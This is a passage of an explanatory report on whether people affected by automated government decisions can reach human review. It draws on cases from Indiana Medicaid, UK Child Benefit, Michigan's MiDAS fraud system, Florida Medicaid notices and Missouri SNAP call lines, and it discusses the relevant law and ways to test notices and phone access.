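# Whether people can reach human review of automated government decisions

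## What a human review route is and what it takes to reach one

Governments use software to decide, wholly or largely, who receives a benefit, how much home care a disabled person gets, how much tax someone owes and who may stay in a country. They usually promise that anyone who disagrees can ask a human to look at the case again. A human review route is the whole path from the automated decision to a human who can change it, whether the agency calls it review, appeal, objection or escalation.

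A case from Indiana shows that a person can have the right to human review and still get it too late to benefit. In the autumn of 2008 Omega Young received a letter telling her to renew her Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. She had ovarian cancer, and according to NPR's *Automating Inequality* (2018), an interview with the author Virginia Eubanks, she rang her local office to say that she was in hospital and could not come to the appointment. The state cut her off for "failure to cooperate". She could no longer afford her medication, and she lost her food stamps and her free transport to medical appointments. A worker from a local council on aging represented her at an appeal hearing in February 2009, and an administrative judge ruled in her favour a few weeks later, according to a press report quoted in Advance Indiana's *More on Daniels welfare privatization*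 (2009). The state restored her benefits on March 2, the day after she died. According to that report, the benefits affected her quality of life but were never a matter of life and death, so the case is not evidence that software caused her death.

### Terms

An *automated decision system* is software that makes a government decision about a person, or produces a result that largely settles it. One example is the system Texas uses for Medicaid renewals. According to a complaint by the National Health Law Program (2024), a US advocacy organisation, the system checks the existing case record and electronic data sources, and renews the person "without staff action" if these hold enough information. Otherwise, it generates a renewal form and posts it.

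Some of these systems are *rules-based*: they apply conditions written in advance, so the same facts always give the same result, for a reason that someone can state. For example, UK Child Benefit payments for older teenagers stop automatically unless a parent confirms that the young person intends to stay in education, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). A *learned system* takes its output from a model fitted to data. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses one to predict which children are likely to become victims of abuse. Eubanks told NPR that the model relies on stand-ins for maltreatment, including repeat calls about the same family, and that callers report Black and biracial families far more often than white ones. A reviewer can check a rules-based result against the written condition, but a learned system may not have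 one.

*Internal review* is reconsideration by the agency that made the decision. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, makes Child Benefit decisions and calls this step Mandatory Reconsideration. An *external appeal* goes to a tribunal, court or other body outside the agency, as when a parent who loses at reconsideration appeals to an independent tribunal. *Escalation* means that someone who cannot change a decision hands the case to someone who can, as when a call handler passes a caller's explanation to a caseworker. Young needed escalation when she told a call centre about her treatment, but New America's *Dismantling the Digital Poorhouse* reports that the message never reached the electronic system. An *override* is a human replacing the system's result, as when an HMRC officer accepts proof of residence and restarts a payment that a data match had stopped.

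### Humans before, after and beside the decision

When an agency says a process involves a human, that person may be doing any of three jobs, only one of which is review. HMRC's recent checks on Child Benefit involved all three. From 2024, HMRC matched claimants against Home Office travel data to find people who had moved abroad without telling it. If a match still stood after some early checks, HMRC suspended the payments at once and wrote to ask for evidence of UK residence.

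In the 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records for signs of a continuing job in the UK. The National Audit Office found that this check removed 12% of the matches before anyone lost a payment. Human review before a decision can therefore protect people who never learn that they were at risk. But the reviewer sees only the file. The payroll check could not help the self-employed, and the travel data showed that a person had planned to travel, not whether they went. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* describes Sharna Vincent, who received a letter in October 2025 about a holiday in Portugal that her family had booked two years earlier. She knew that they had been too ill to go, but the file did not show this.

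Review begins once the claimant can put such a fact to someone with authority over the case. At HMRC, the claimant could first put it to the official who weighed the evidence and decided whether to continue or end the payments, and later raise it in a reconsideration or an appeal.

HMRC staff also answered questions by phone, handling more than 22,500 calls about the first full rollout between August 2025 and February 2026. In October and November, HMRC began letting claimants confirm their eligibility by phone without further documents. The call total includes both these claimants and earlier callers, who could not settle the matter by phone. If an agency counts every employee who handles a case as "human oversight", it can truthfully report a lot of oversight even when nobody can correct a decision.

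### The five steps

A challenge has to pass through five steps before it does the person any good.

1. The agency tells the person about the decision, the reason for it and the way to challenge it.
2. The person gets through to someone who can take up the challenge.
3. The agency or tribunal accepts the challenge and decides it in time.
4. The reviewer has the power and the information to change the result.
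5. The agency carries out the correction.

Each step can help only the people who got past the one before it, so the shares multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that nine people in ten get through each of the five steps. About 59% would end up with a corrected decision. If four of the steps never failed but the telephone line let through only one caller in five, the route would work for one person in five, and better training for the reviewers would not change that. A good result at one step is therefore weak evidence that the whole route works. A person whose notice went to an old address gets no help from an excellent tribunal, and a person who wins there still needs somebody to change the record and restart the payment.

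Multiplying the odds of each step slightly simplifies how real routes work. People can retry a failed step, which improves their odds but uses up time they may need at the third step. Someone who is in hospital, homeless or a poor reader of official English is also likely to have trouble at several steps, and an average over all claimants hides how bad that person's odds are. Young knew that she had lost her benefits, an advocate got her a hearing, the judge had the power to rule for her and the state carried out the ruling, but the process took one day too long.

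### What "reachable" means

In this report's working definition, a review route is *reachable* when an affected person can get a review, before the harm is done, from a human with the power and information to change the decision. This test is stricter than asking whether the law grants a right of review, because a statute can grant that right to everybody while the helpline is always busy or the only official who answers cannot see the file. The route must also work for the person actually affected, who may be ill or short of money, and not just for a well-advised claimant with a lawyer.

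"Before the harm is done" is the hard part of the definition because people will disagree about when harm begins. Harm is most sensibly taken to begin when a person loses something that a later correction will not give back. That may be months after a suspension for a family with savings, but it was almost immediate for Young. HMRC paid £27.05 a week for a first child in 2026-27, and an official might reasonably say that suspending a payment of that size does no lasting damage as long as the money arrives later. HMRC has told Parliament that it backdated payments to everyone it confirmed as eligible, but backdating does not undo a missed rent payment or weeks of anxiety. The National Audit Office notes press reports of both financial and emotional effects. By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, about £63 each. HMRC pointed to the low totals for complaints and compensation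 as a sign of how claimants had fared, but people had to show loss or distress to receive anything, so the totals are weak evidence of how much harm occurred.

### Where the right comes from

In the United States the right rests on the constitutional rule that a state may not deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that the government must give welfare recipients notice and an evidentiary hearing before it cuts off their benefits. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court let the government stop disability benefits before holding a full hearing, and it told judges to weigh the person's interest, the risk of error and the burden on the government. Whether the full hearing must come before or after the cut therefore depends on the benefit. The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion piece,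 argues that agencies now follow the *Goldberg* rule in form only, because the notice gives just a code as the reason and the appeal comes after the harm.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Such decisions are allowed if the person has consented or a contract requires them, but the organisation must then offer at least human intervention, a chance for the person to give their view and a way to contest the result. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, note that under the guidance this means internal review, but that the guidance does not specify how to conduct one. Governments will more often rely on another exception, for decisions that EU or national law authorises. In that case the authorising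 law must lay down "suitable measures", and the Regulation's text does not list human intervention among them. Article 22 also covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a decision can fall outside it if an official takes a real part beforehand, and the person then has no right under the article to human intervention afterwards.

The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22 in a package known as the Digital Omnibus, but the article has not changed. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), of the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), objected in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that automation could become lawful simply because an organisation had designed its service around it. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the member states' first compromise text appeared to have dropped the change to Article 22's structure. The member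 states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament will begin only when the Parliament has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D, which allow solely automated decisions more widely and keep the tight restrictions mainly for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations that make significant decisions this way must tell the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act treats a decision as solely automated when it has no "meaningful human involvement", so a token signature should not remove these rights.

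Most people who challenge a benefit decision will use the programme's ordinary administrative appeal rather than the constitution or data protection law. The Indiana Code's *Decisions appealable to office* lets a Medicaid applicant appeal when the state denies an application or fails to act on it within a reasonable time, whether a clerk or a computer was responsible. This is the broadest of the three sources, but people can appeal only decisions, and Huggins's *Addressing Disconnection* shows that Australian courts have treated a human mental process as part of a decision. An output that no official considered may therefore fall outside the law meant to govern it. Newer rules specific to AI, including a US federal requirement for appeals in high-impact uses and the EU AI Act, add to these older rights.

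### The case for automating first and reviewing on request

There is a serious argument for letting software decide cases and having humans review only the decisions people object to. Most cases are routine. A Texan whose records prove her eligibility keeps her insurance without filling in a form, and each case the software settles gives caseworkers more time for harder ones. Software also applies the same test to everyone. Eubanks, a critic of these systems, grants that automation can limit the harm done by caseworkers who discriminate, though she thinks it shifts bias elsewhere more than it removes it.

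HMRC's pilot is a good example of what data matching can do. Child Benefit goes to about 6.9 million families, and HMRC may hear nothing from a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday. HMRC sent the details of 200,000 claimants to the Home Office instead of asking every claimant to reconfirm from time to time. It opened enquiries on fewer than 2% of the 200,000 and found 61% of those ineligible. It expected the full programme to return £14 for every pound spent.

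But the argument holds only if there are few enough errors for the reviewers to handle, people who receive wrong decisions ask for human review and can do so easily, and a later correction makes up for what they lost in the meantime.

The first full rollout, from August 2025, strained all of these assumptions. The experienced staff HMRC had planned to use were not available in time, and it judged the payroll check too complicated for their temporary replacements, so it moved the check to the end of the process. It then opened 23,794 enquiries. The National Audit Office estimates that 38% of the cases proved ineligible, while 59% were either eligible or dropped out at the payroll check. HMRC attributes the lower rate of ineligible cases to its decision to accept confirmation by telephone. The shortage of staff that makes automation attractive had also removed the safeguard, and HMRC had to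 handle the resulting telephone calls. At the end of October it stopped opening new enquiries so that it could deal with those already open.

People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Dublin and over the land border all looked like emigrants, because the data always missed that return journey. Unlike a careless clerk's scattered mistakes, an error in data matching affects everyone in the same position, so they all need human review at once.

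Asking also took effort. Claimants who had travelled to European Economic Area countries received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. Indiana had gone much further in Young's time. The state replaced about 1,500 local caseworkers with online forms and regional call centres, and Wu's *Welfare Cuts and Well-Being* lists zero tolerance for errors and long telephone waits among the burdens that followed.

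Agencies find it hardest to check their assumptions about people who don't reply. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (January 2026) reported that about 5,600 people had not answered HMRC's letters or calls, and that HMRC deemed them to have left the country. Many probably had. But the record looks the same for a parent who never opened the letter as for one who moved to Spain, and a review that happens only on request will not distinguish between them.

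HMRC kept the data match for the second rollout, from March 2026, but restored a payroll check at the start and gave claimants a month to prove their eligibility before it suspended payments. It began with no more than 50 new cases a week. This keeps most of the benefit of automation and lets people object before they lose money, but it means paying some ineligible claimants for another month.

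## Being told about the decision and the right to challenge it

People have to know about a decision before they can challenge it, and some of the parents who never answered HMRC may not have opened its letters. The notice (the letter or online message that announces a decision) is often the only information a person has about it.

### What a notice has to do

A notice has to arrive while there is still time to act. It fails if the agency mails it to an old address or puts it in an online account that the person no longer opens. *Case Explainer* (Avery, DeBriere and colleagues, 2026), an account by lawyers on the families' side, reports that Jennifer V., a mother in Florida, learned from a medical provider that her one-year-old daughter was about to lose Medicaid.

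The person must then be able to tell that the agency has made a decision and whom it concerns. Agencies obscure this when they send contradictory letters or present an accusation as a request for information. Australia's government did the latter under its Robodebt scheme when it wrote to people asking them to explain a discrepancy in their income.

The notice also needs to give a reason that the person could prove wrong. Florida used the phrase "Eligibility requirements not met", which is too vague to disprove with a payslip or birth certificate. If software made the decision, the agency should disclose this and name the data the software used. People who know that a computer compared two wage records can look for a mismatch between them. They won't think to question a risk score if they don't know it was used to select them.

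Finally, the person needs to know where to send a challenge, by what date, and whether payments will continue in the meantime. A notice can include all of this information and still fail if an ordinary reader cannot find or follow it.

### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to identify benefit fraud and impose penalties. According to Government Technology, the software ran without human backup until 7 August 2015 and handled cases from as far back as 2007. Some people therefore had to account for wages from about six years earlier.

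An ordinary difference in bookkeeping could lead to a fraud accusation. Northern Express (2025) describes a claimant, Martin, whose part-time employer paid her every two weeks. She reported half of each payment as her weekly income, while her employer reported her actual pay for each week. When the figures did not match, MiDAS recorded fraud without human review. Martin won her case after a year and a half, but learned the details of the accusation only at the very end.

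The claimants in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a class action in the Michigan courts, alleged that when MiDAS flagged someone, it sent a questionnaire and allowed ten days for an answer. The questionnaire often went, they said, to an online account that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended. If no answer came, or if the software treated the answers as signs of intent to defraud, it issued a finding of fraud, which the person had 30 days to protest. The state settled the case, so these allegations never went to trial. In April 2016, the state auditor found that the agency had failed in 2014 to give proper notice to the people MiDAS accused, which meant that they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

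The best-known figure about MiDAS, a 93% error rate, covers only the fraud cases that the state re-examined, about two-fifths of those the system flagged. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the 93% and put the number of flagged cases at 53,633. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reported that the state re-examined 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965. The agency did the re-examination itself after federal officials raised concerns, according to a Guardian report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. The figure is credible for those cases because an agency has little reason to exaggerate its own errors.

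That error rate does not apply to every MiDAS case, because the agency first reviewed those that the computer had decided alone. It then turned to roughly 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 of these and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of the reversals, the agency had originally averaged wages that employers had reported quarterly. The error rate in these cases was about half that of the computer-only cases, though the two groups may have differed in ways other than staff involvement.

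The last count is the most relevant to notice. In August 2017 the agency announced the results for more than 62,000 cases in which a person had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. It reversed about 44,000 of them, or about 70%, and refunded $20.8 million (WKAR, *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M*, 2017). The lack of an appeal was therefore not a reliable sign that the decision was right.

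The state did not readily reopen these cases. The governor's office had argued that state law barred reviews of cases more than a year old. According to Michigan Public (2016), Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, replied that the US Department of Labor took a different view of cases in which the state had not followed federal rules. Levin also complained that the state agency was still breaking federal law on due process and notification nine months after it said it had stopped letting the computer decide cases.

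In February 2017 the agency settled a separate federal lawsuit. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the agreement codified the practices it had adopted since August 2015, when it ended fully automated fraud findings. Court-ordered rights to damages and a state payment came too late for claimants who had needed a proper letter in 2014. In *Bauserman*, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that claimants could seek damages from the state for due process violations, and the state agreed later that year to pay $20 million.

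### Florida's Medicaid letters

Florida's Medicaid letters usually gave a reason for the decision, but the reason was often useless to the people who received it. The state's Department of Children and Families reviewed the Medicaid eligibility of more than four million people in the year from April 2023, after a pandemic rule against removing people from the program ended. Families who lost coverage sued in August 2023 in *Chianne D. v. Weida*.

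The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Findings of Fact & Conclusions of Law* (2026) describes the largely automatic process that produced the letters. A caseworker enters income and household data, and a mainframe dating from 1991 determines who qualifies. The caseworker then confirms the result, and software assembles a letter from templates overnight. The department prints about 100,000 notices a day. Caseworkers handle about 600 cases a month and do not see the letters before they go out.

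The explanation in each letter came from a list of stock phrases, each with its own code. The department had about 576 codes for Medicaid, including 86 for telling people they were ineligible, and caseworkers could choose a code but not change its wording. Managers allowed them to use "You are receiving the same type of assistance from another program" for people who were losing full Medicaid because of their income and moving to Medically Needy, a scheme that covers nothing each month until the person has run up a set amount of medical bills. The wording of another code was that no household members were eligible, because of income "and/or" a change in circumstances. When lawyers asked a senior official how a recipient could tell which requirement they had failed, she answered, "They wouldn't be able to know." The legal citation for the excess income code was to a rule on cash assistance,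 not Medicaid.

The software also combined every decision about a household on a given day into one letter, apparently to avoid sending people several. Chianne D., a mother in Jacksonville, received 11 pages with eight sections on health benefits. One section listed her newborn son as ineligible because the household's income was too high, and another, several pages later, listed him as still eligible. When she called the department, an agent read the letter and wrongly told her that the baby was losing coverage, according to The Florida Trib's *Appeals court upholds ruling that Florida’s Medicaid termination notices were unconstitutional* (2026).

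Much of the evidence on whether people could understand the letters came from the department's own staff. At trial, William Roberts, who works in its Medicaid policy unit, tried to work out from a letter how many people the department had counted in a household. The letter listed seven names, the internal record had six people and the correct number was eight. The Florida Trib reports that the department counted six people in Jennifer V.'s family, which lowered their monthly income limit from $6,110 to $4,868, and recorded their income as $6,456.99 a month when they had reported $4,727.10. Their reported income was below even the lower limit, but the letter contained none of these figures, so the parents could not see either mistake.

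This is strong evidence that the letters were hard to understand, since even the people best placed to understand them could not, but it does not show what share of recipients misread them. Florida argued that the trial had revealed only four mistaken terminations among four million reviews. Judge Marcia Morales Howard replied that she had heard enough about the process to see a significant risk of error throughout it, according to Avery and colleagues.

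The online account held no explanation beyond the letters, though Florida also argued that people could find what they needed outside the letters. When the software moved someone to Medically Needy, it deleted the screen with the calculation that had ended their full coverage. The department's fullest explanation was a supervisor's review, which came only after a person asked for a hearing, and the letters discouraged people from asking. Until October 2023 they carried a warning that anyone who lost a hearing would have to repay "any benefits", which was not the department's policy for Medicaid.

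On 6 January 2026 Judge Morales Howard ruled that the letters violated the constitutional right to due process. She barred Florida from ending anyone's family Medicaid over income until it fixed the letters. Each letter must now state clearly that coverage will end, for whom and why. It must also give the household size and income that the department counted, the person's eligibility category, and enough information to work out which income limit applied. The state had to send corrected notices to people it had already cut off, and by 1 May it had sent about a million.

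Florida appealed, and its lawyer told the judges in August that due process required notices to state only the action, its date and a reason, according to WLRN's *Judges grill DeSantis administration attorney over Medicaid termination letters* (2026). The federal appeals court upheld the ruling on 4 November 2026. Judge Barbara Lagoa explained that people who are told only that their income is too high cannot tell whether the department used the wrong income, household, category or limit, so they do not know what to object to. She added that the order did not require agencies to reproduce every internal calculation. The injunction stands, according to the National Health Law Program's *Chianne D. et al v. Jason Weida, Middle District of Florida*, and it was unclear in early November whether Florida would go to the Supreme Court.

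### Testing delivery, comprehension and reasons

An agency could catch most of these faults with three checks, without waiting for a lawsuit. The sample sizes and pass marks below are suggestions, and agencies should set stricter ones for programmes whose mistakes do more damage.

To check whether notices arrive in time, testers draw 400 unfavourable decisions at random from the decision records, because a list of letters sent would omit any decision that never produced a letter. For each case they note when the notice went out, whether it went to the newest address on file, whether the post came back and, for online notices, when someone opened the message. Then they contact the person and ask when the notice arrived. A case passes if the person received the notice with at least two-thirds of the time to challenge the decision still left. If no more than 12 of the 400 cases fail, the agency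 can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 5%.

Testers should count anyone they cannot find as a failure, because people who have moved are the hardest to trace and the most likely to have missed the letter. They should sample people who get notices only online separately, or the overall average will hide their results. The test cannot show whether the person who opened a letter read it or was the intended recipient.

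To check whether people understand the letter, testers interview 200 recipients soon after delivery, with the letter in front of them. They ask what the agency has decided and about whom, why, and what the person can do about it and by when. Two people separately score the answers against the case file. A reasonable pass is 180 correct answers on the decision and the person it affects, and 160 on the reason, what the person can do and the deadline. This standard is lenient, because a 10% error rate in a programme that ends coverage for 100,000 people means 10,000 of them could misunderstand the decision itself. Interviewers should correct any mistake immediately, since the person's deadline is already running.

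Before interviewing recipients, an agency should run a cheaper test by asking trained staff to explain the letter without opening the case file. If they cannot, as happened in Florida, the agency can rewrite it first. Interviews probably make a letter seem clearer than it is, because people who agree to take part may be better readers and will read more carefully than they would at home. Interviews also fail to catch false reasons, because a recipient can understand a reason that is false.

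To catch false reasons in notices, a reviewer who did not handle the case compares the stated reason with the file and checks the facts, figures and legal citation. If a random sample of 300 notices has no errors, the true error rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. But a few common codes will dominate a random sample, so testers should also pull at least five notices for every code in use. For Florida's 86 ineligibility codes, that means another 430 notices. One false reason should be enough to fail a code, since everyone who receives it gets the same words. A notice also fails if the file no longer holds the calculation. Florida's department used to run monthly case reviews that checked whether the decision was correct and the letter was in the right language, but they did not check the reason code.

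This check misses errors in the file itself. A letter telling Jennifer V. that the department had counted six people would have passed because it matched the file. But she could have spotted the mistake at once, which is the best argument for putting the figures in the letter.

### The objection that fuller notices cost more and confuse people

Officials have some reason to resist longer letters. Florida's notices draw on 28 linked software applications, and the department had put off redesigning them until the sixth year of a modernisation project estimated to cost $183 million. More detail can also make it harder for people to find the one sentence they need.

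Florida's letter was already 11 pages long, yet it left out the household size and income, which the department had in its records. Once the court ordered the department to include them, it did so within months, without waiting for the new computer system. In November 2023, without any such order, Oregon's health authority restored benefits to people it had found over the income or resource limits and paused further closures until it had improved its notices.

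Trials of redesigned notices suggest that layout matters a good deal. Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020), in *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court*, studied a summons form that New York City had redesigned to make the key information stand out. The new form reduced missed court dates by about 13%. This supports clearer forms, but it doesn't show how much detail a benefit letter should contain.

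In April 2024 the Florida department added instructions to its letters on how to get a faster hearing for an urgent health need. Requests for these hearings rose from one or two a month to as many as ten a week, according to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. The numbers are small and other things were changing at the same time, but it looks as though people had needed faster hearings but hadn't known how to ask for them.

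The larger burden of a good notice may be the appeals it prompts. Lynn Hearn, legal director of the Florida Health Justice Project, which helped bring the lawsuit, told The Florida Trib that clearer letters may be leading to more appeals. She also said that the state's appeals office is badly backlogged and that people are not getting the coverage they are due while they wait for a hearing.

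## Getting through to a person

Anyone who spots a mistake in a notice will probably want to phone the agency and explain it. They need a phone number, which Australia's Robodebt letters left out, and the call has to reach an employee who can open the case and act on it. Court records from Missouri show, call by call, how people can fail to reach such an employee.

Missouri's Department of Social Services runs the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly food stamps, in the state. Applicants must complete an interview, by phone or in person, and usually another each year to keep their benefits. If no interview is on file 30 days after someone applies, the department's software denies the application, however many times the person has called.

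The phone line handled these compulsory interviews, not appeals, so its failure rates don't measure how many people fail to reach an appeals office. An appeals office may get fewer calls, and people can often appeal in writing. But the same measurements work for appeals lines, because people who call to appeal also have to get through a menu, an identity check and a queue before a deadline. In Missouri, the interview was also the applicant's last chance to reach a human before the software denied the application.

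### From the menu to the caseworker

Callers first heard a recorded menu, according to *Holmes v. Knodell*, a 2024 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri in a lawsuit that began in February 2022. Andrew Dallas, who has epilepsy and often feels confused after his seizures, called about ten times in three days to get help with his renewal forms. On at least three calls, he could not get past the language prompts. The menu had no option for requesting help with a disability, so callers who needed help using the phone line had to get through the menu before they could ask for it.

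Callers then gave the software a case number or Social Security number and a date of birth, and it checked whether the case needed an interview. If so, the call went to the interview line, which the department called Tier 3. Other calls went to a general information line, Tier 1. The sorting depended on accurate records. Denise Davis applied online in November 2022, but the department never registered her application, so the software would have had no record that she needed an interview.

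The department's phone system could hold any number of calls, but the department set a limit for each queue. When a queue was over its limit, the software added a safety margin, which was two hours in May 2023, to the estimated wait. If the total ran past closing time, the software played a message and ended the call. With a 6 p.m. closing time, a 2 p.m. call to a queue over its limit would fail if the estimated wait exceeded two hours. In the first half of 2023, the centre routinely began turning callers away by 2 p.m.

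The phone system offered appointments only to callers who had joined a queue, so the callers it turned away never heard the offer, even though they most needed an appointment. There is a reasonable case for a cut-off, since nobody gains by holding until the office shuts.

Joining the queue did not guarantee an answer either. Mary Holmes, who had throat cancer and no internet access, waited two hours one day in January 2022 after a recording told her that 472 people were ahead of her. The next day there were 692, and she gave up after an hour and 37 minutes. The department denied her application in February because she had not been interviewed. Davis sometimes waited two or three hours, until fewer than 100 people were ahead of her, before a recording told her to call back later and the system cut her off. When she rang her local office instead, the call went automatically to the call centre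 and she was back on hold.

Davis reached a worker on 1 February 2023. The worker asked for her case number, accepted her Social Security number instead, and then hung up. The phone records show a connected call of 5 minutes and 52 seconds, so an agency that counts answered calls would record it as a success.

The department also used software to ring applicants the day after it registered their applications. The software typically had 1,300 to 2,500 calls to make each day, and most people got one call. If they pressed 2 to say they had no time to talk, the software never called them again. If they pressed 1 to go ahead, they could still end up on hold. The same staff handled these calls and the interview line, and outgoing calls took priority, so people who had missed theirs waited longer when they rang back. Applicants could book a phone appointment, but there were only 15 slots an hour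 for the whole state, and people could use them for any business with the department.

People who found a lawyer could get an interview sooner. At an early hearing, the judge suggested that the applicants' lawyers pass on the names of people who could not get an interview. They passed on just over three dozen names, and the department promptly interviewed those people. Treasure Dowell, a mother of five, needed this help. She had called three times a day for nearly a month without speaking to anyone, according to The Pitch's *‘Broken system’*, and had already lost a month's benefits, worth $1,339. The department could act quickly on a few cases, but most callers had no lawyer to pass on their names.

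### What the usual measures leave out

Contact centres usually report an average wait, an abandonment rate and sometimes a count of calls turned away. Suppose 1,000 people each call a line once. The software turns away 400, and 200 of the remaining 600 hang up while waiting. Staff answer the other 400 after an average of 50 minutes, but in 40 of these calls the agent cannot open the case or loses the connection. This leaves 360 callers, or 36%, who reach someone who can act.

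The average wait in this example covers only the 400 people whose calls staff answered. The Missouri court likewise described its figure as the time a caller waited before speaking to a representative. Such an average leaves out everyone who gave up and everyone the system refused, so an agency could lower it by refusing more calls. If the software in the example turned away 600 callers instead of 400, the queue would be shorter and the average wait would fall, but staff would speak to no more people than before.

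The abandonment rate is the share of callers who hang up before anyone answers. In the example it is 33% of the people in the queue but 20% of all callers, so an agency has to say which group the rate is based on. The rate would also fall if the system refused more calls, because refused callers never join the queue and aren't counted as hanging up. The Pitch reported that 32% of callers in Missouri's interview queue gave up in July 2023, after an average of 21 minutes.

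The state's lawyers put some of the blame on callers, arguing that following the interview rules was "each applicant's responsibility" and noting that the people suing had sometimes hung up. Some callers surely could have waited longer. But an abandoned call is better evidence about the wait than about how much the caller wanted help. People were using prepaid minutes or looking after small children, and Davis's experience shows that holding for hours might achieve nothing.

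Calls turned away are easier to count, provided that the agency labels them consistently. Until early 2023, the department told refused callers only to try again later. It then began giving them a list of alternatives, such as the website, online chat and local offices. After that change, it relabelled these calls from "deflected" to "redirected", although the callers still could not reach a call centre worker.

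All of these measures count calls, and one person may make many. If Dowell had got through on her sixtieth attempt, the success rate would be under 2% by call and 100% by person. The per-person rate alone would hide a month of failed calls, while the per-call rate alone would suggest that almost nobody got an interview. The better measure is the share of people who reach someone able to act, along with the number of attempts and days it took. Missouri could have calculated this because callers had to enter a case or Social Security number before they reached the interview queue.

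### The rulings in Missouri

In May 2024 Judge Douglas Harpool ruled that the way the department ran SNAP violated federal food assistance law, the constitutional right to due process and the Americans with Disabilities Act. In July 2023 callers had waited more than 50 minutes on average, and the system had turned away 64,053 calls to the interview line. The department had estimated that it would need about 400 staff working only on interview calls to answer 80% of them within two minutes, which it described as the standard for private call centres. It had 200 to 300 staff, who also handled other calls, texts and online chats.

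The department said it had hired and trained staff, paid overtime and used outside firms for Medicaid calls to free workers for interviews. Average waits had reached three hours at some point after January 2022, so 50 minutes could count as progress. Harpool acknowledged some improvement but called it too little. He also doubted that the state lacked the money, since the federal government pays for all SNAP benefits and at least half the cost of running the programme.

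A year later he found no progress. The March 2025 figures come from *Holmes v. Bax* (2025), an order in which the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri set out what the state had to fix.

| March 2025 | General line (Tier 1) | Interview line (Tier 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 1 h 2 min 13 s | 49 min 37 s |
| Longest wait | 4 h 46 min 25 s | 6 h 3 min 55 s |
| Calls the system turned away | 15,990 | 50,488 |
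| Calls the customer disconnected | 12,799 | 15,896 |
| Average wait before disconnecting | 28 min 36 s | 37 min 11 s |

The average wait on the interview line was almost the same as in July 2023. The system turned away fewer calls, but people who gave up waited about 16 minutes longer than before. The table does not give a success rate because the order leaves out the number of calls staff answered.

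Harpool also wrote that the state had rejected a "shocking 48.22%" of SNAP applications solely because the applicant had not completed an interview. This is probably not a share of all applications. His earlier ruling put the figure at half of applications in one month of 2023 and, elsewhere, at more than half of denials in July 2023. The monthly reports he had ordered were supposed to give the percentage of denials. Missouri Independent's *Missouri is still illegally denying food assistance despite court order* reports, citing court records, that the state denied 56% of applications for this reason in March 2025.

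It matters whether the 48.22% is a share of denials or of applications. If the state received 1,000 applications and denied 400, 193 of them for missed interviews, those 193 would be 48% of denials but only 19% of applications. The 2025 order required the state to bring these rejections down to 20% of all applications, so on these invented numbers Missouri would already have complied. Anyone using the 48.22% should quote the court's wording and add that the figure may describe denials.

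The order's other target was for 90% of callers to wait no more than 20 minutes. It set no limit on the number of calls the system could turn away, so the state could shorten the wait by refusing more people. But other parts of the order discouraged this. The department had to offer appointments to callers it turned away, and it could no longer deny an application for a missed interview if the applicant had made "reasonable attempts" to complete one. Two refused calls to the interview line counted as reasonable attempts, as did two calls with holds of more than 15 minutes each. An agency that handles appeals could adopt a similar rule and use its phone records to extend the deadline for people who had tried to call.

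Fewer people seem to have lost out after the order. In September 2025, 37% of denials were solely for a missed interview, according to *SNAP Advocates Defend Victories in Lawsuit Over Missouri SNAP Dysfunction* (2025), a press release from the National Center for Law and Economic Justice, which represents the applicants. The share was more than half in July 2023. The centre had no reason to flatter the state, so the fall is probably real, but one month's figure is not enough to tell whether it lasted or whether the order caused it.

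The state appealed, and in August 2026 the federal appeals court ruled partly for each side. Shepherd (2026), writing for the panel in *Holmes v. Bax*, agreed that the department had violated Holmes's and Davis's right to due process. The state had argued that people could ask for a hearing after it denied their applications. Shepherd answered that a later hearing cannot make up for the loss of money for food, and that giving applicants real access to interviews was a comparatively modest burden. He also upheld Dallas's disability claim.

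But the court threw out Harpool's order. It held that private individuals cannot sue under the parts of the SNAP law he had relied on, that he had failed to consider whether the applicants had another adequate legal remedy, and that his order was too broad because it changed the system for everyone in the state. The court sent the case back to him, and any new order must be no broader than the three applicants need. All three already receive SNAP. The ruling supports the principle that a right to an interview means little if nobody answers the phone, but it removed the targets that would have helped other callers.

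### When the phone line is the only way in

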